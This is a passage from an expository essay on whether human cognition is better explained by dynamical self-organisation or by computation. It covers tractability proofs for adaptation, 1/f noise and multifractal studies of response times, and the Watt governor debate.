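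The system's path to a solution depends on the number of clauses per statement. With 200 statements and three clauses per statement, paths that start close together flow smoothly towards a solution, but with 4.25 clauses per statement they quickly separate and wander erratically. That ratio is just below the threshold of about 4.26, above which almost no randomly chosen set of three-part clauses has a solution. The behaviour is chaotic because tiny differences at the start lead to completely different paths, and transient because it ends when the system reaches a solution.

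Near the chaotic range, a tiny change in any starting value may send the system to a different solution, whether or not the change is relevant to the task. People's sensitivity to context is more selective, so this chaos is a poor explanation of how trivial details can affect their behaviour.

### The price of a short running time

Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai tested the solver on problems made of random three-part clauses near the limit, with up to 150 statements. The time needed to solve a given share of the problems grew roughly as the number of statements to the power of 1.66, so doubling the number of statements only about tripled the time.

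However, V can fluctuate by exponentially large amounts. When Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai simulated the solver on a digital computer, the number of steps needed to follow its path accurately also grew exponentially. Each K_m lies between 0 and 1, so V can become enormous only if some of the weights do. In a person, a weight would have to be something physical, such as a firing rate or the force of a muscle, and a neuron cannot fire a billion times faster than usual. A body with limited weights would have to take longer or risk getting stuck.

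Clock time is also a poor measure of how much work a continuous system does. If dy/dt = −y, then y falls to a little over a third of its size in one second. If dy/dt = −1000y, the same fall takes a thousandth of a second, although y passes through the same values. Rewriting an equation can even compress an infinitely long process into a finite time. Aaronson objects that physics does not allow this. A machine that did each step in half the time of the one before would reach the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, in fewer than 150 steps, and most physicists think it makes no sense to speak of shorter times.

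In *Polynomial Time Corresponds to Solutions of Polynomial Ordinary Differential Equations*, Bournez, Graça and Pouly (2016) proposed measuring the length of a system's path through the space of all its variables. This length does not change when the system runs faster. They proved that, for differential equations built from polynomials, the problems a system can solve along a path of polynomial length are exactly the problems in P. On this measure, the equations offer no general escape from intractability, although van Gelder contrasted dynamical systems with digital computers.

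Their theorem does not apply directly to the solver, because it covers fixed equations that receive each problem as a starting state, whereas Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai write new equations for each set of clauses. But the solver's path is still exponentially long when it includes the weights, which can climb from 1 to astronomical values. Ercsey-Ravasz and Toroczkai report that the path grows only as a power of the number of statements, but they measure only how far the values s_i travel.

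The solver is more useful to dynamicists as a measure of difficulty. *Order-to-chaos transition in the hardness of random Boolean satisfiability problems* (2016) measures a problem's difficulty by the rate at which paths escape from the chaos towards a solution. Problems with the same number of statements and clauses differ widely in difficulty, so we couldn't tell how long a person should take to satisfy the constraints on the catch by counting them.

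### Good enough configurations

*A high-performance analog Max-SAT solver and its application to Ramsey numbers* (Molnár, Varga and colleagues, 2018) extends the solver to problems where the goal is to satisfy as many clauses as possible. This may seem closer to what people do, but a looser standard makes the problem easier only if it is loose enough.

Suppose each clause contains three different statements, and a coin toss decides whether each statement is true. A clause fails only if all three statements are false, which has a probability of one in eight. With 40 clauses, this method satisfies 35 on average and takes almost no time. Yet Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that guaranteeing any fraction above seven eighths is NP-hard, even when all the clauses can be satisfied at once.

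For this family of problems, finding a "good enough" solution can therefore be either trivial or as hard as NP-hard problems in general. A dynamicist who relies on approximation therefore has to say how much error is acceptable in the body's solution.

In 2011 Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij raised a similar objection to Bayesian theories of cognition. Bayesian theorists often respond to concerns about intractability by saying that the brain only approximates the calculations. Kwisthout and colleagues pointed to proofs that approximating them can be intractable too. They accepted that brains might use the approximate methods the theorists proposed, but argued that merely calling a method approximate does not explain how it finishes in time.

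Randomness does not easily avoid intractability either. Suppose a randomized procedure finds a correct configuration half the time, whatever the constraints. Running it up to ten times reduces the chance of failure to about one in a thousand, which makes it nearly as good as a procedure that always works. Most computer scientists think that no fast procedure of this kind exists for NP-hard problems.

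A method that works well in the situations people usually face is more promising. *Theory Before the Test* gives the example of an animal choosing where to forage. A theory might limit the animal to five sites, or allow more sites only if each contains enough food. Either limit makes the problem tractable, but under the first the animal should struggle when there are too many sites, and under the second when food is scarce. Calling a method "good enough" becomes an explanation when the theorist can say where the method should fail.

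### The outfielder

A well-known rule for catching a ball shows how much the surroundings can simplify a task. A baseball outfielder can run so that the image of a high ball keeps rising steadily, rather than try to predict from the ball's speed and direction where it will land.

The rule works because of how balls fly. If one ignores air resistance, a ball that spends T seconds in the air has a height of (g/2)t(T − t) after t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If it moves towards the player at a horizontal speed v, its horizontal distance from the landing point is v(T − t). For a player who is already standing at the landing point, the tangent of the angle at which the ball appears above the horizon is

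$$\tan\theta = \frac{(g/2)\,t\,(T-t)}{v\,(T-t)} = \frac{g\,t}{2v}$$

The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate. The next table gives its value for a ball that travels at 15 metres per second horizontally and lands after four seconds:

| Time since the hit | Player 5 m too far forward | Player at the landing point | Player 5 m too far back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
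| 2 seconds | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 3 seconds | 1.47 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

If the rise speeds up, the player should run back, and if it slows down, forward. A player who keeps the rise steady will arrive where the ball comes down without having worked out where that is. Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes found that skilled catchers run in a way that fits this rule.

Dynamicists see the outfielder and the ball as a single coupled system, while computational theorists can describe the outfielder's rule as an algorithm that turns a visual input into a change of running speed. On either account, the problem is easy because one visible quantity contains the information the player needs.

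The rule explains less about the cup. The ball is in the air for four seconds, so the player can correct many errors, but the cup reaches the floor in 0.45 seconds, which leaves little time for correction. The rule also doesn't explain how the player's joints and muscles combine to produce the running, or why the player is trying to catch the ball. It also has to be learned or evolve before anyone can use it.

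### Adapting a toolbox of rules

*Environments That Make Us Smart* describes the mind as an "adaptive toolbox" of simple heuristics, each suited to particular surroundings. A heuristic is quick because it ignores most of the available information. Its success depends on where it is used, so the set of heuristics needs to fit the environment.

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, asked how hard it is to find a toolbox that fits. In their model, a heuristic is an ordered list of cues, and the first cue that applies determines the action. A heuristic for a falling cup might be to pull back if the tea is boiling, bat the cup aside if there is a laptop underneath, and otherwise grab it. Another list of cues selects the heuristic. The toolbox's score is the proportion of situations in which it produces a satisfactory action.

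With ten possible actions and ten events that could serve as cues, there are about 4.3 × 10⁴⁵ toolboxes. That number alone does not prove that finding a good one is hard, as the example of the tree-shaped body showed. But Rich and colleagues proved that finding a toolbox of limited size that reaches a fixed minimum score is NP-hard for any minimum above zero, even one so low that the toolbox can fail most of the time. The problem remains NP-hard when a suitable toolbox is guaranteed to exist.

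Rich and colleagues proved that adapting a toolbox remains NP-hard even when it already fits its surroundings and they change by only one event, action or situation at a time. A small change in the world can require changes throughout the toolbox, so a process that makes one small improvement at a time may get stuck.

A defender of the toolbox can reply that evolution evidently succeeded, perhaps by luck. Rich and colleagues compare this to explaining 100 tails in a row by saying that a fair coin happened to land that way. That is possible, but a better explanation would give a reason why tails was likely. They accept that the hard cases in their proofs may never occur in nature, but want theorists to identify what rules those cases out.

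### Moving the work to evolution

*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* extends these results to minds made entirely of specialised modules, and to minds that balance the quality of a decision against the resources needed to make it. Theorists designed both kinds of mind to act quickly, but finding a suitable one is NP-hard. A mind that always chooses the best action by checking every possibility would be easy to find, and therefore easy to evolve, because a short general program can do this. However, it would be too slow to be practical.

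Moving the work to learning and evolution still helps to explain speed, because it spreads the preparation for a fast catch over years or millions of years. But when the number of possibilities grows exponentially, even that much time can be too little. An undirected search with 10³⁰ trials could cover every combination of only about 100 yes-or-no features. Natural selection is more efficient because it builds on earlier successes. But Heimann and colleagues point out that a population's adaptation can be viewed as a series of small improvements, like the settling of a Hopfield network. Evolution could therefore also be slow or get stuck, depending on how the traits it acts on affect one another.

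There is some evidence that adaptation can find shortcuts. Wijnia, Wareham and van Rooij (2014), in *Can Tractable Algorithmic-level Explanations Be Evolved?*, used simulated evolution to produce neural networks for a constraint-satisfaction model of coherence, where the task is to decide which beliefs fit together. Mathematicians already knew fast methods for cases where certain features of the problem are small, and the evolved networks exploited these features in the same way. The result covers only one simulated task, but it shows that an evolutionary process can discover the kind of restriction van Rooij asks theorists to look for.

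### What makes adaptation easier

In *Ignorance is Bliss*, Wareham, Kwisthout and colleagues looked for such restrictions in a simple robot with no map or central plan. The robot moves on a grid of squares, some with obstacles, and can sense which types of square are nearby. Its controller consists of layers, each with a rule such as "if there is a red square but no blue one, go north". Some layers can block or replace the output of others. The task is to adapt the controller so that the robot can get from any free square to any other.

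Wareham and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard even if the grid never changes and the adaptation only alters the links between existing layers. They then asked which limits would make it tractable. Limiting the number of changes does not help, but limiting what the robot can distinguish does. The next table compares their results with those of Rich and colleagues:

| System | Limit | Adaptation |
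|---|---|---|
| Toolbox | Only two possible actions | NP-hard |
| Toolbox | Only one heuristic | NP-hard |
| Toolbox | Surroundings change one detail at a time | NP-hard |
| Robot | Only links between existing layers can change | NP-hard |
| Robot | Few distinguishable features, with any added layers coming from a given set | Tractable |
| Robot | Few distinguishable features and short rules, with newly designed layers allowed | Tractable |

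Adaptation is easier when a system can distinguish only a few features, because its rules have fewer differences to take into account. A simple animal might therefore adapt quickly, but it would also be less sensitive to context, and dynamicists want to explain context sensitivity as well as speed. A person who notices more about a falling cup can respond more appropriately, but each extra detail makes it harder to find a good set of responses.

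Wareham and colleagues suggest that creatures with richer senses might still adapt quickly if they detect only certain kinds of information or sense only what is nearby. It is an open question whether such limits would be enough.

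## Whether human behaviour bears the marks of self-organisation

Proofs about settling and adaptation can show what would make self-organisation slow, but not whether people's behaviour self-organises. Dynamicists of the complex-systems strand have looked for evidence that it does in people's movements and response times. They reason that self-organising systems, from heated liquids to lasers, behave in recognisable ways near a tipping point, whatever their parts are. If cognition works like that, people should sometimes switch abruptly from one way of doing a task to another, as listeners do between hearing "say" and hearing "stay". Their behaviour should become more disordered just before the switch, because the old pattern is losing its stability. When they repeat an act many times, their performance should contain 1/f noise, because near criticality a disturbance can spread among processes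 that run at very different speeds.

### Disorder before a discovery

In 2009 Stephen, James Dixon and colleagues looked for such a jump in reasoning. They showed people pictures of interlocking gears, told them which way one gear turned, and asked which way another would turn. People began by tracing the motion from gear to gear with a finger. Many later discovered that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions, so they only needed to know whether the number of gears in between was odd or even.

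Stephen and colleagues recorded finger movements in one set of experiments and eye movements in another. Their analysis marks every pair of moments at which the movement is in nearly the same state. When a whole stretch of movement repeats, the marks form a line, and a longer repetition forms a longer line. The measure of disorder is the entropy of the line lengths,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

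where p_i is the share of lines with length i. If all the lines have the same length, H is 0, and if four lengths are equally common, it is 2. In the finger experiments, entropy rose to a peak and then fell before people discovered the shortcut. Changes in entropy also predicted the discovery in the eye-movement study. When the experimenters made the display itself less predictable, people found the shortcut sooner, as a dynamicist would expect if disorder helps a system to leave its old pattern.

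The result with the unpredictable display is the best evidence because the experimenters changed something and got the effect they had predicted. But entropy can peak without a phase transition. Suppose someone gradually replaces tracing with counting. The entropy of their choice between the two methods is 0 bits while they only trace, 0.47 when they count a tenth of the time, 1 when they count half the time, and 0 again once they only count. If the choice affects how their fingers and eyes move, two stored methods that compete for control could produce the same rise and fall.

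Wallot, Lee and Kelty-Stephen (2019), in *Switching between reading tasks leads to phase-transitions in reading times*, applied a similar analysis to people who read one word at a time at their own pace. Partway through, the material switched from connected text to a list of random words, or the reverse. Wallot and colleagues expected a drawn-out transition in both directions. They found consistent signs of one when the material switched to random words, but mixed signs when it switched to connected text, where second-language readers showed them somewhat more strongly than native speakers.

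### How to measure 1/f noise

Most of the debate has been about 1/f noise. To look for it, an experimenter asks someone to repeat a simple act about a thousand times and treats the response times as a signal. Mathematically, the signal is a sum of waves, some of which rise and fall within a few trials and others over hundreds. A wave's power is proportional to the square of its height. If f is a wave's frequency in cycles per trial, its power in many such signals is roughly

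$$S(f) \propto \frac{1}{f^{\beta}}$$

The spectral exponent β shows how strongly slow waves dominate. It is the slope, with the sign reversed, of a graph of the logarithm of power against the logarithm of frequency:

| Noise | β | Power of a 100-trial wave compared with a 10-trial wave | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | the same | 0.5 |
| Pink (1/f) | 1 | 10 times | 1 |
| Brown | 2 | 100 times | 1.5 |

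In white noise, each response is independent of the others. In brown noise, each one equals the previous response plus a random step. Pink noise, or 1/f noise, lies between them, so a slow response makes slow responses somewhat more likely for many trials afterwards. According to *Temporal Structure in Sensorimotor Variability* (Perquin, van Vugt and colleagues, 2023), researchers usually count a series with a β between 0.5 and 1.5 as 1/f noise.

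The last column gives the exponent from another common method, detrended fluctuation analysis. Researchers subtract the average response time from each response, keep a running total of the differences, and divide that total into windows of n trials. They then fit a straight line to each window and calculate how far the total typically strays from it. This distance grows as n^α, so making the windows four times as long doubles it for white noise and quadruples it for pink noise. For ideal signals up to brown noise, α = (1 + β)/2.

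Van Orden, Holden and Turvey reported 1/f noise in 2003 for two tasks, responding to a signal and reading single words aloud. They took the noise as evidence that the response comes from a soft-assembled, interaction-dominant system, whose slow and fast processes continually affect one another. Many theorists had assumed instead that the processes behind each response begin with the stimulus and end with the response, in which case what happened 50 trials earlier should make little difference.

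Other researchers have found similar patterns in mental rotation, visual search and speech, though the pattern is weaker in some tasks than in others. Papo (2014), in *Functional significance of complex fluctuations in brain activity*, cites studies of decision-making in which harder tasks made the noise more like white noise. Dynamicists can explain this, because a task that keeps changing disturbs people's own fluctuations. *An interaction-dominant perspective on reading fluency and dyslexia* accordingly describes 1/f noise as clearest when people repeat the same task in stable conditions.

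### Pink noise from independent processes

Wagenmakers and Farrell, with Roger Ratcliff, had been arguing since 2004 that 1/f noise need not come from interactions. A few independent processes can produce it if they run on different timescales. Suppose that three influences on response time are equally strong on average, and that each carries over from one trial to the next according to

$$x_{t+1} = e^{-1/\tau}x_t + \text{noise}$$

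where τ is roughly the number of trials over which the influence fades. Let τ be 1 for an after-effect of the last stimulus, 10 for drifting attention and 100 for changes in alertness. None of the three affects the others. The power of their sum, in arbitrary units, is as follows:

| Length of wave | From τ = 1 | From τ = 10 | From τ = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 trials | 2.2 | 19.9 | 143.4 | 165.5 |
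| 100 trials | 2.2 | 14.4 | 4.9 | 21.5 |
| 10 trials | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.2 |

The power falls about 76-fold as the frequency rises 100-fold, which gives a β of 0.94, so anyone who measured only the slope would call this pink noise. The power of this sum levels off for waves longer than about 600 trials, whereas the power of ideal pink noise would keep rising. But a session of 1,000 trials contains only one or two waves of that length, so the difference is barely detectable.

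A dynamicist can reply that the three influences were chosen to give the right answer, and that it would be a strange coincidence if independent processes had suitable strengths and timescales in one task after another. This would be a good reply if the exponents were always close to 1, but they vary a great deal between tasks and people, and different mixtures of independent processes would also produce that variety.

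*Self-Organized Criticality, Plasticity and Sensorimotor Coupling* (Aguilera, Barandiaran and colleagues, 2015) reports that Van Orden and colleagues regarded pink noise, or 1/f noise, as a necessary consequence of self-organised criticality but not as sufficient evidence for it. Self-organised criticality is criticality that a system reaches without outside tuning. On their view, a clear absence of pink noise would count against the theory. But Aguilera and colleagues add that some measurements of a critical system may not show it. A theorist who relies on this caveat has to say in advance which measurements should show pink noise.

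### Flexibility in the Go/NoGo task

Even if pink noise alone cannot settle whether human behaviour is self-organised, the way it varies with people's abilities might. Simola, Zhigalov and colleagues tested two explanations that make opposite predictions in *Critical dynamics of endogenous fluctuations predict cognitive flexibility in the Go/NoGo task* (2017). If long-range correlations show that the brain is near criticality, where it can easily change state, people with stronger correlations should be more flexible. If the correlations merely show that the system's past continues to influence it, those people should be less flexible.

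In the experiment, 27 people saw a coloured diamond every second. They had to press a key for one colour, which appeared on 75 per cent of trials, and hold back for the other. Each person did two sessions of 1,000 trials, with the colours swapped for the second. The exponent α averaged 0.73, compared with 0.56 when Simola and colleagues shuffled the response times, and ranged from 0.54 to 0.95. People pressed the key on about 19 per cent of the trials on which they should have held back. Those with higher exponents tended to make fewer of these errors, with a correlation of −0.35. Among the 21 people who were also tested on copying a complicated figure, those with higher exponents tended to copy it more accurately.

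Simola and colleagues conclude that the results favour criticality, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A correlation of −0.35 accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in errors, and they calculated it from two points per person, as though they had tested 54 people instead of 27. With 27 people, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 7 per cent of the time. The average β from the spectrum was also only about 0.25, closer to white noise than to pink. Explanations other than these two are also possible. For instance, people who gradually adjust how cautious they are might make fewer errors and also have response times similar to those on neighbouring trials.

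Perquin and colleagues found the opposite relation in a task where people press a key in time with a metronome. Better performance went with weaker correlations across trials. The two results might be reconciled if the metronome task rewards consistency and the Go/NoGo task rewards flexibility, but Perquin and colleagues point out that most tasks require both, which makes it hard to predict which result to expect.

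They also asked whether the pattern is a lasting feature of a person. In the metronome task it partly was. The spectral exponent in one session accounted for about 59 per cent of the variation in the other session, though for α the figure was only 22 per cent. But a person's exponent in one task did not predict their exponent in another. If the exponent measured how close a person's brain usually is to criticality, one would expect at least some correlation between tasks. A dynamicist who thinks a new system forms for each task would not expect it, but on that view one can learn little about the person from the exponent.

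### A computer mouse that stops working

Dynamicists of this strand also claim that the self-organising system can extend beyond the body. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger observed that a person hammering smoothly attends to the work and hardly notices the hammer until something goes wrong with the tool. Dotov, Nie and Chemero (2010) based an experiment on this observation in *A Demonstration of the Transition from Ready-to-Hand to Unready-to-Hand*. If a working tool and its user form a single interaction-dominant system, 1/f noise should appear where the hand meets the tool and disappear when the tool fails.

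Six students used a computer mouse to herd a dot that kept moving away from the pointer, while they counted backwards by threes. About halfway through each 60-second trial, a fault made the pointer jump around at random near its proper position for three seconds. Dotov and colleagues measured hand acceleration and calculated the exponent α for successive five-second blocks. It was well above the white-noise level of 0.5 before the fault, dropped during it, and recovered afterwards. In a second experiment, with nine people in the analysis, the fault lasted six seconds and people's counting slowed sharply.

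Dotov and colleagues had hoped for a complete change to white noise, but the exponent stayed slightly above 0.5 even during the fault. They argue that this fits a tool that has become awkward but not useless. A simpler explanation for the drop is that the fault made the pointer jump at random, and someone correcting random jumps will move more erratically whether or not the mouse was ever part of their cognitive system. The slower counting shows that the fault took up attention, which an information-processing theory also predicts.

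Sanches de Oliveira, Riehm and Annand, in *Bee-ing In the World*, share the dynamical outlook but reject the idea that the system breaks down. In their view, a person with a faulty mouse is still interacting with it, and is now trying to find out what is wrong. They asked ten students in virtual reality to keep facing a moving bee, and calculated an exponent similar to α for the gap between the bee and where the student was facing. The exponent averaged about 0.33 when students could see and hear the bee, 0.53 when they could only hear it, and 0.68 when the sound no longer revealed its position.

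The exponent therefore rose as students lost contact with the bee but fell when the mouse stopped working properly. This is probably because the two experiments measured different things. The bee wandered roughly at random, so when students could no longer follow it, the gap drifted slowly, as the bee's path did. An exponent can reflect the task and the choice of measurement as much as the kind of system that produced the behaviour.

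### Multifractal tests

The three experimenters in the mouse study soon accepted that a system dominated by its components can also produce 1/f noise. In Nie, Dotov and Chemero (2011), in *Readiness-to-hand, extended cognition, and multifractality*, they turned to a stricter test. The basic idea is to calculate separate exponents for small and large fluctuations. Let F be the typical distance from the fitted line in one window of length n. A version of the method averages the windows according to

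$$F_q(n) = \left(\text{mean of } F^q\right)^{1/q} \propto n^{H(q)}$$

A large positive q gives most weight to the windows with large fluctuations, and a large negative q to those with small ones. If H(q) is the same for every q, a single exponent describes the whole signal; if it varies, the signal is multifractal. The sum of three independent influences described above is not multifractal, although a short recording of it can appear so by chance. This test can therefore, in principle, rule out that sum as an explanation.

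Nie and colleagues used a related method on the original mouse data. The spread of exponents averaged 0.236 before the fault and 0.202 during it, a small but statistically significant drop. It was still 0.199 after the mouse started working again. They had not predicted this, and suggest that the fault had tired people out. If a narrow spread means that hand and tool no longer form a single system, they remained separate for the rest of the trial, although α and the rate of counting recovered.

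A wide spread can also arise from ordinary features of a recording, so researchers now usually compare it with the spread in surrogates, which are artificial series with the same values and nearly the same spectrum as the original, but reordered to remove any nonlinear structure. In *Tool Embodiment Is Reflected in Movement Multifractal Nonlinearity*, Pratviel, Deschodt-Arsac and colleagues (2022) did this for 74 students who herded three simulated sheep, 36 with a bare hand tracked by cameras and 38 with a mouse. With 40 surrogates for each recording, 174 of 180 hand recordings and 187 of 190 mouse recordings passed this test.

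The test behind the pass rates of 97 and 98 per cent is lenient. Pratviel and colleagues compared each recording's spread with the average for its 40 surrogates. With that many surrogates the average is very precise, so a recording passes if its spread differs from the average by only about a third of the surrogates' standard deviation. A recording no different in kind from its surrogates would still pass about three times in four, or three times in eight if only a wider spread counted. The real recordings passed more often than that, so the movements probably do contain nonlinear structure. A stricter test would require each recording to have a wider spread than nearly all of its surrogates.

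Even a strict test would only exclude linear processes. Suppose a controller has a fixed rule that keeps the hand almost still while the sheep are near the centre and moves it quickly when one strays. Scrambling the recording would even out the difference between still and fast stretches, so the original would tend to look more multifractal than its scrambled surrogates, even though a stable component had produced it.

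The experiment also had no condition that should have failed the test, such as a tool people could not get used to. Nearly every recording passed, so the result cannot show that the test detects whether a tool has become part of the system. The spread was wider with the mouse than with the hand alone. Pratviel and colleagues interpret this as a richer set of interactions once the system includes a tool, but a difference between sliding a mouse and a gloved hand across a table might also explain it.

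The best support for the mouse result comes from *Cognitive and movement measures reflect the transition to presence-at-hand* (Dotov, Nie and colleagues, 2017), a later study by partly the same team. It used a stronger fault in a similar game. People performed worse during the fault but remembered more of the features irrelevant to the task, and a second experiment replicated both effects. Multifractal measures again suggested that the tool was less integrated while it malfunctioned. The behavioural findings are therefore fairly solid, but they do not depend on the multifractal interpretation.

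### The demand for concrete models

Ambiguities like these are why Wagenmakers, van der Maas and Farrell called for formal models in *Abstract concepts require concrete models*. The complex-systems approach predicts that a number will differ from 0.5, or that a spread will exceed that of its surrogates, but rival theories often predict the same. A formal model would have to predict the size of the effect for a particular task, and other researchers could then show that it was wrong.

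A standard illustration of self-organised criticality is a pile of grains in which dropping single grains sets off avalanches of every size. Aguilera and colleagues cite the finding that rice piles behave this way but sand piles do not, because friction stops a moving grain of rice more easily. So knowing that a pile consists of interacting grains is not enough to predict how it will behave.

Aguilera and colleagues took up the challenge with a simulated robot that can move towards either of two lights. Three oscillators control it, and each changes its phase θ_i according to

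$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \omega_i + I_i + \sum_j K_{ij}\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$$

Here ω_i is oscillator i's own pace, I_i is its input from the light sensors, and K_ij is the strength with which oscillator j pulls i towards j's phase. These strengths change whenever an oscillator strays too far from its preferred relation to the others. The robot's behaviour showed robust 1/f noise and a wide multifractal spectrum, and experiments on the model indicated that the noise required both the changing connections and strong coupling with the surroundings. The model makes the dynamicists' idea precise, but Aguilera and colleagues did not fit it to human data. It therefore shows that such a system can produce 1/f noise, but not that people produce it in the same way.

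Holden and Rajaraman (2012), in *The Self-Organization of a Spoken Word*, compared formal descriptions with the times that people take to begin reading a word aloud. The durations of independent, successive stages add up, whereas the effects of processes that amplify one another multiply. Three factors that each lengthen a response by 20 per cent would together lengthen it by 60 per cent if their effects added, but by 73 per cent if they multiplied. Multiplication also produces a longer tail of very slow responses. In data from 30 people and then from 470, distributions based on multiplication and power laws described the times better than two standard distributions based on adding stages.

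This test is fairer than most because the result could have favoured the additive theory. But such distributions are hard to tell apart, as Holden and Rajaraman acknowledge. Effects would also multiply without mutual influence in a chain of components where each scales the output of the one before.

There are also computational models of 1/f noise. Perquin and colleagues describe one for tapping in time with a tone, in which each response depends partly on the last and the person slowly alternates between two modes of responding. Together, these two assumptions reproduce the observed pattern. Zhu, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the structure of cognitive noise*, found that 1/f noise and long-tailed response times occur together in the same tasks, although earlier models explained only one or the other. They also showed that both can be generated by a sampling algorithm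 that explores possible answers in mostly small steps, with some large ones. An explicit procedure can therefore produce the patterns that dynamicists attribute to self-organisation.

### Timescales and the falling cup

Even if 1/f noise does come from self-organisation, it has little to do with the speed of a single act. Simola and colleagues measured correlations over periods of 15 to 250 seconds, while a falling cup reaches the floor in less than half a second. In their data, the exponent was unrelated to average response speed (the correlation was 0.01), so the people whose behaviour looked most critical were no faster than the rest.

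The signs of a transition suggest that reorganising can be slow. People in the gear experiments discovered the shortcut only after working through a series of problems. Wallot and colleagues predicted a lasting disturbance in reading because they thought a reader's system needs time to assemble itself for a new task. This agrees with van Rooij's point that settling takes time. A dynamicist would need a different and much quicker kind of assembly to explain the catch.

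Long-range correlations are more relevant to context, since they show that people's responses depend on their own history. But most of that history does not matter to the task. A slow key press 50 trials ago has no bearing on whether someone should press the key now, and a person who let such things affect the catch would probably do worse. The Go/NoGo errors are closer to the sensitivity that needs explaining, because people had to change their response when a colour changed, although they were told in advance which colour mattered.

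A more direct test would estimate how close someone is to a tipping point just before an unexpected event, and use that estimate to predict how quickly and suitably they respond. In the finger model, a system near its tipping point is easy to dislodge but recovers slowly from a disturbance, so an experimenter could nudge a person's hand, time its recovery, and then let the cup fall.

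## Whether the two kinds of explanation compete

Suppose that experiment showed that people whose hands recovered slowly from a nudge also switched more readily between grabbing the cup and batting it aside. A dynamicist would say that their attractors were shallow. A computational theorist could say that their brains were giving less weight to an old plan and more to new information. Both could be right if a person can be a dynamical system and a computational one at the same time. Whether that is possible depends on what counts as computing. The standard test case is the centrifugal governor, an eighteenth-century device that regulated the speed of steam engines.

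### The Watt governor

James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed when its load changes. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a heavy ball. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage partly closes the valve that lets in steam. When the engine slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens again.

In 1995 van Gelder compared this device with an imaginary computational governor, which measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates how far to move the valve, moves it and starts again. Watt's device goes through none of these steps. If θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, Ω the speed of the spindle, l the length of the arms, g the acceleration due to gravity and r the friction, then

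$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = \Omega^2\cos\theta\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

The arms come to rest where the outward pull of the rotation balances gravity, at cos θ = g/(lΩ²). Arms 25 centimetres long settle at 43 degrees when the spindle turns 70 times a minute and at 56 degrees when it turns 80 times. The angle also controls the flow of steam, and therefore the engine's speed, so the arms and the engine continually affect each other.

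Van Gelder thought it too simple to say that the angle represents the speed, even though each resting angle corresponds to one speed. While the engine is changing speed, the angle does not match its speed and is also helping to determine it. He also saw no separate steps that could count as operations on a representation. He suggested that the mind may be more like the governor than like a Turing machine, the idealised digital computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape.

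In *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, Eliasmith (1997) asked what the governor could contribute to a theory of mind. One can prove that a system is equivalent to a Turing machine, because a Turing machine has an exact mathematical definition, but nobody can prove that a brain is "relevantly similar" to a governor. Brains are also not made of governors in the way that connectionist networks are made of simple units. The governor is therefore only an analogy, and connectionists had already shown that a system can do cognitive tasks without manipulating symbols.

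However, an example can refute a general claim without defining a class of systems. The governor shows that a machine can regulate something without calculating, even if it shows little about harder tasks. For example, a person who saves a contract from spilt tea uses something a friend said last week, whereas the governor keeps no record beyond the present position and motion of its parts.

Eliasmith's objection about representation is stronger. Van Gelder allowed that dynamical models of cognition could contain representations, such as attractors or trajectories, so it is unclear why the angle of the arms should not count as one. He had also said that a device with representations will normally compute as well, so allowing them weakened his case that cognition is something other than computation. His main example of a dynamical model of high-level thought did not help his case either. Jerome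 Busemeyer and James Townsend, who devised the model, described it as computational, and the decision it dealt with, to eat when hungry, is a doubtful example of high-level thought.

### Three meanings of "computation"

Much of this disagreement comes from the word "computation", which can mean the step-by-step manipulation of discrete symbols, any rule-governed processing of information, or any physical process that implements a function. The next table applies these definitions to four systems:

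| System | Manipulates discrete symbols | Processes information by rules | Implements a function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | yes | yes | yes |
| Settling network with graded units | no | yes | yes |
| Watt governor | no | disputed | yes |
| Liquid heated from below | no | no | yes |

Van Gelder argued against computational accounts in a narrow sense of "computation", but accepted that some dynamical systems compute in a wider sense. He also warned that a system isn't a digital computer just because a computer can calculate its behaviour, as a laptop can calculate the orbit of a planet. Eliasmith objected that hardly anyone else used the word so narrowly. Connectionists call their networks computational, and Newell regarded symbol systems as one kind of computer among others. Van Gelder had proposed in *The Proper Treatment of Cognition* (1992) that all cognitive systems are dynamical systems,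 and that the rival schools differ over which kind of dynamical system suits a given aspect of cognition.

The widest definition, by contrast, includes too much. A heated liquid turns a difference in temperature into a pattern of rolls, and so implements a function, but we can explain the rolls without saying what the liquid computes. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle went further, arguing that any physical object runs any program under a suitable interpretation. Even if they exaggerated, a definition that covers heated liquids does not identify anything distinctive about thought.

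The dynamicists' arguments from speed and context work only against narrow kinds of computation, such as a long series of steps carried out by slow components. Neither argument applies to parallel networks or networks that settle into a stable state, and these still compute in the sense of processing information by rules. To show that cognition is not information processing at all, a dynamicist would have to show that nothing in the brain carries information about anything else in a way that guides behaviour, and response times can't establish whether that is so.

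Computational theorists also need the middle definition. The narrow one requires symbols, which many of their models lack, and the widest would make their claim true of everything.

Van Rooij's argument does not depend on which definition is right, because it applies to any settling process that a step-by-step procedure could imitate without taking vastly more steps.

### One system under two descriptions

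A simulated creature that Randall Beer and two colleagues analysed in 2007 is both dynamical and computational. It had three artificial neurons whose activity followed differential equations. One smell signalled edible food and another signalled inedible food, and the experimenters sometimes swapped the smells. The creature had evolved in simulation to open its mouth at the right times and to change its behaviour after a swap.

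Beer and his colleagues recorded the state of the three neurons at the end of each smell and each reward or punishment. The recorded states fell into separate clusters. They treated each cluster as a single state and extracted a finite-state machine, a simple computer that moves between a limited number of states according to its inputs. The machine follows one cycle while the first smell means food and another while the second smell does.

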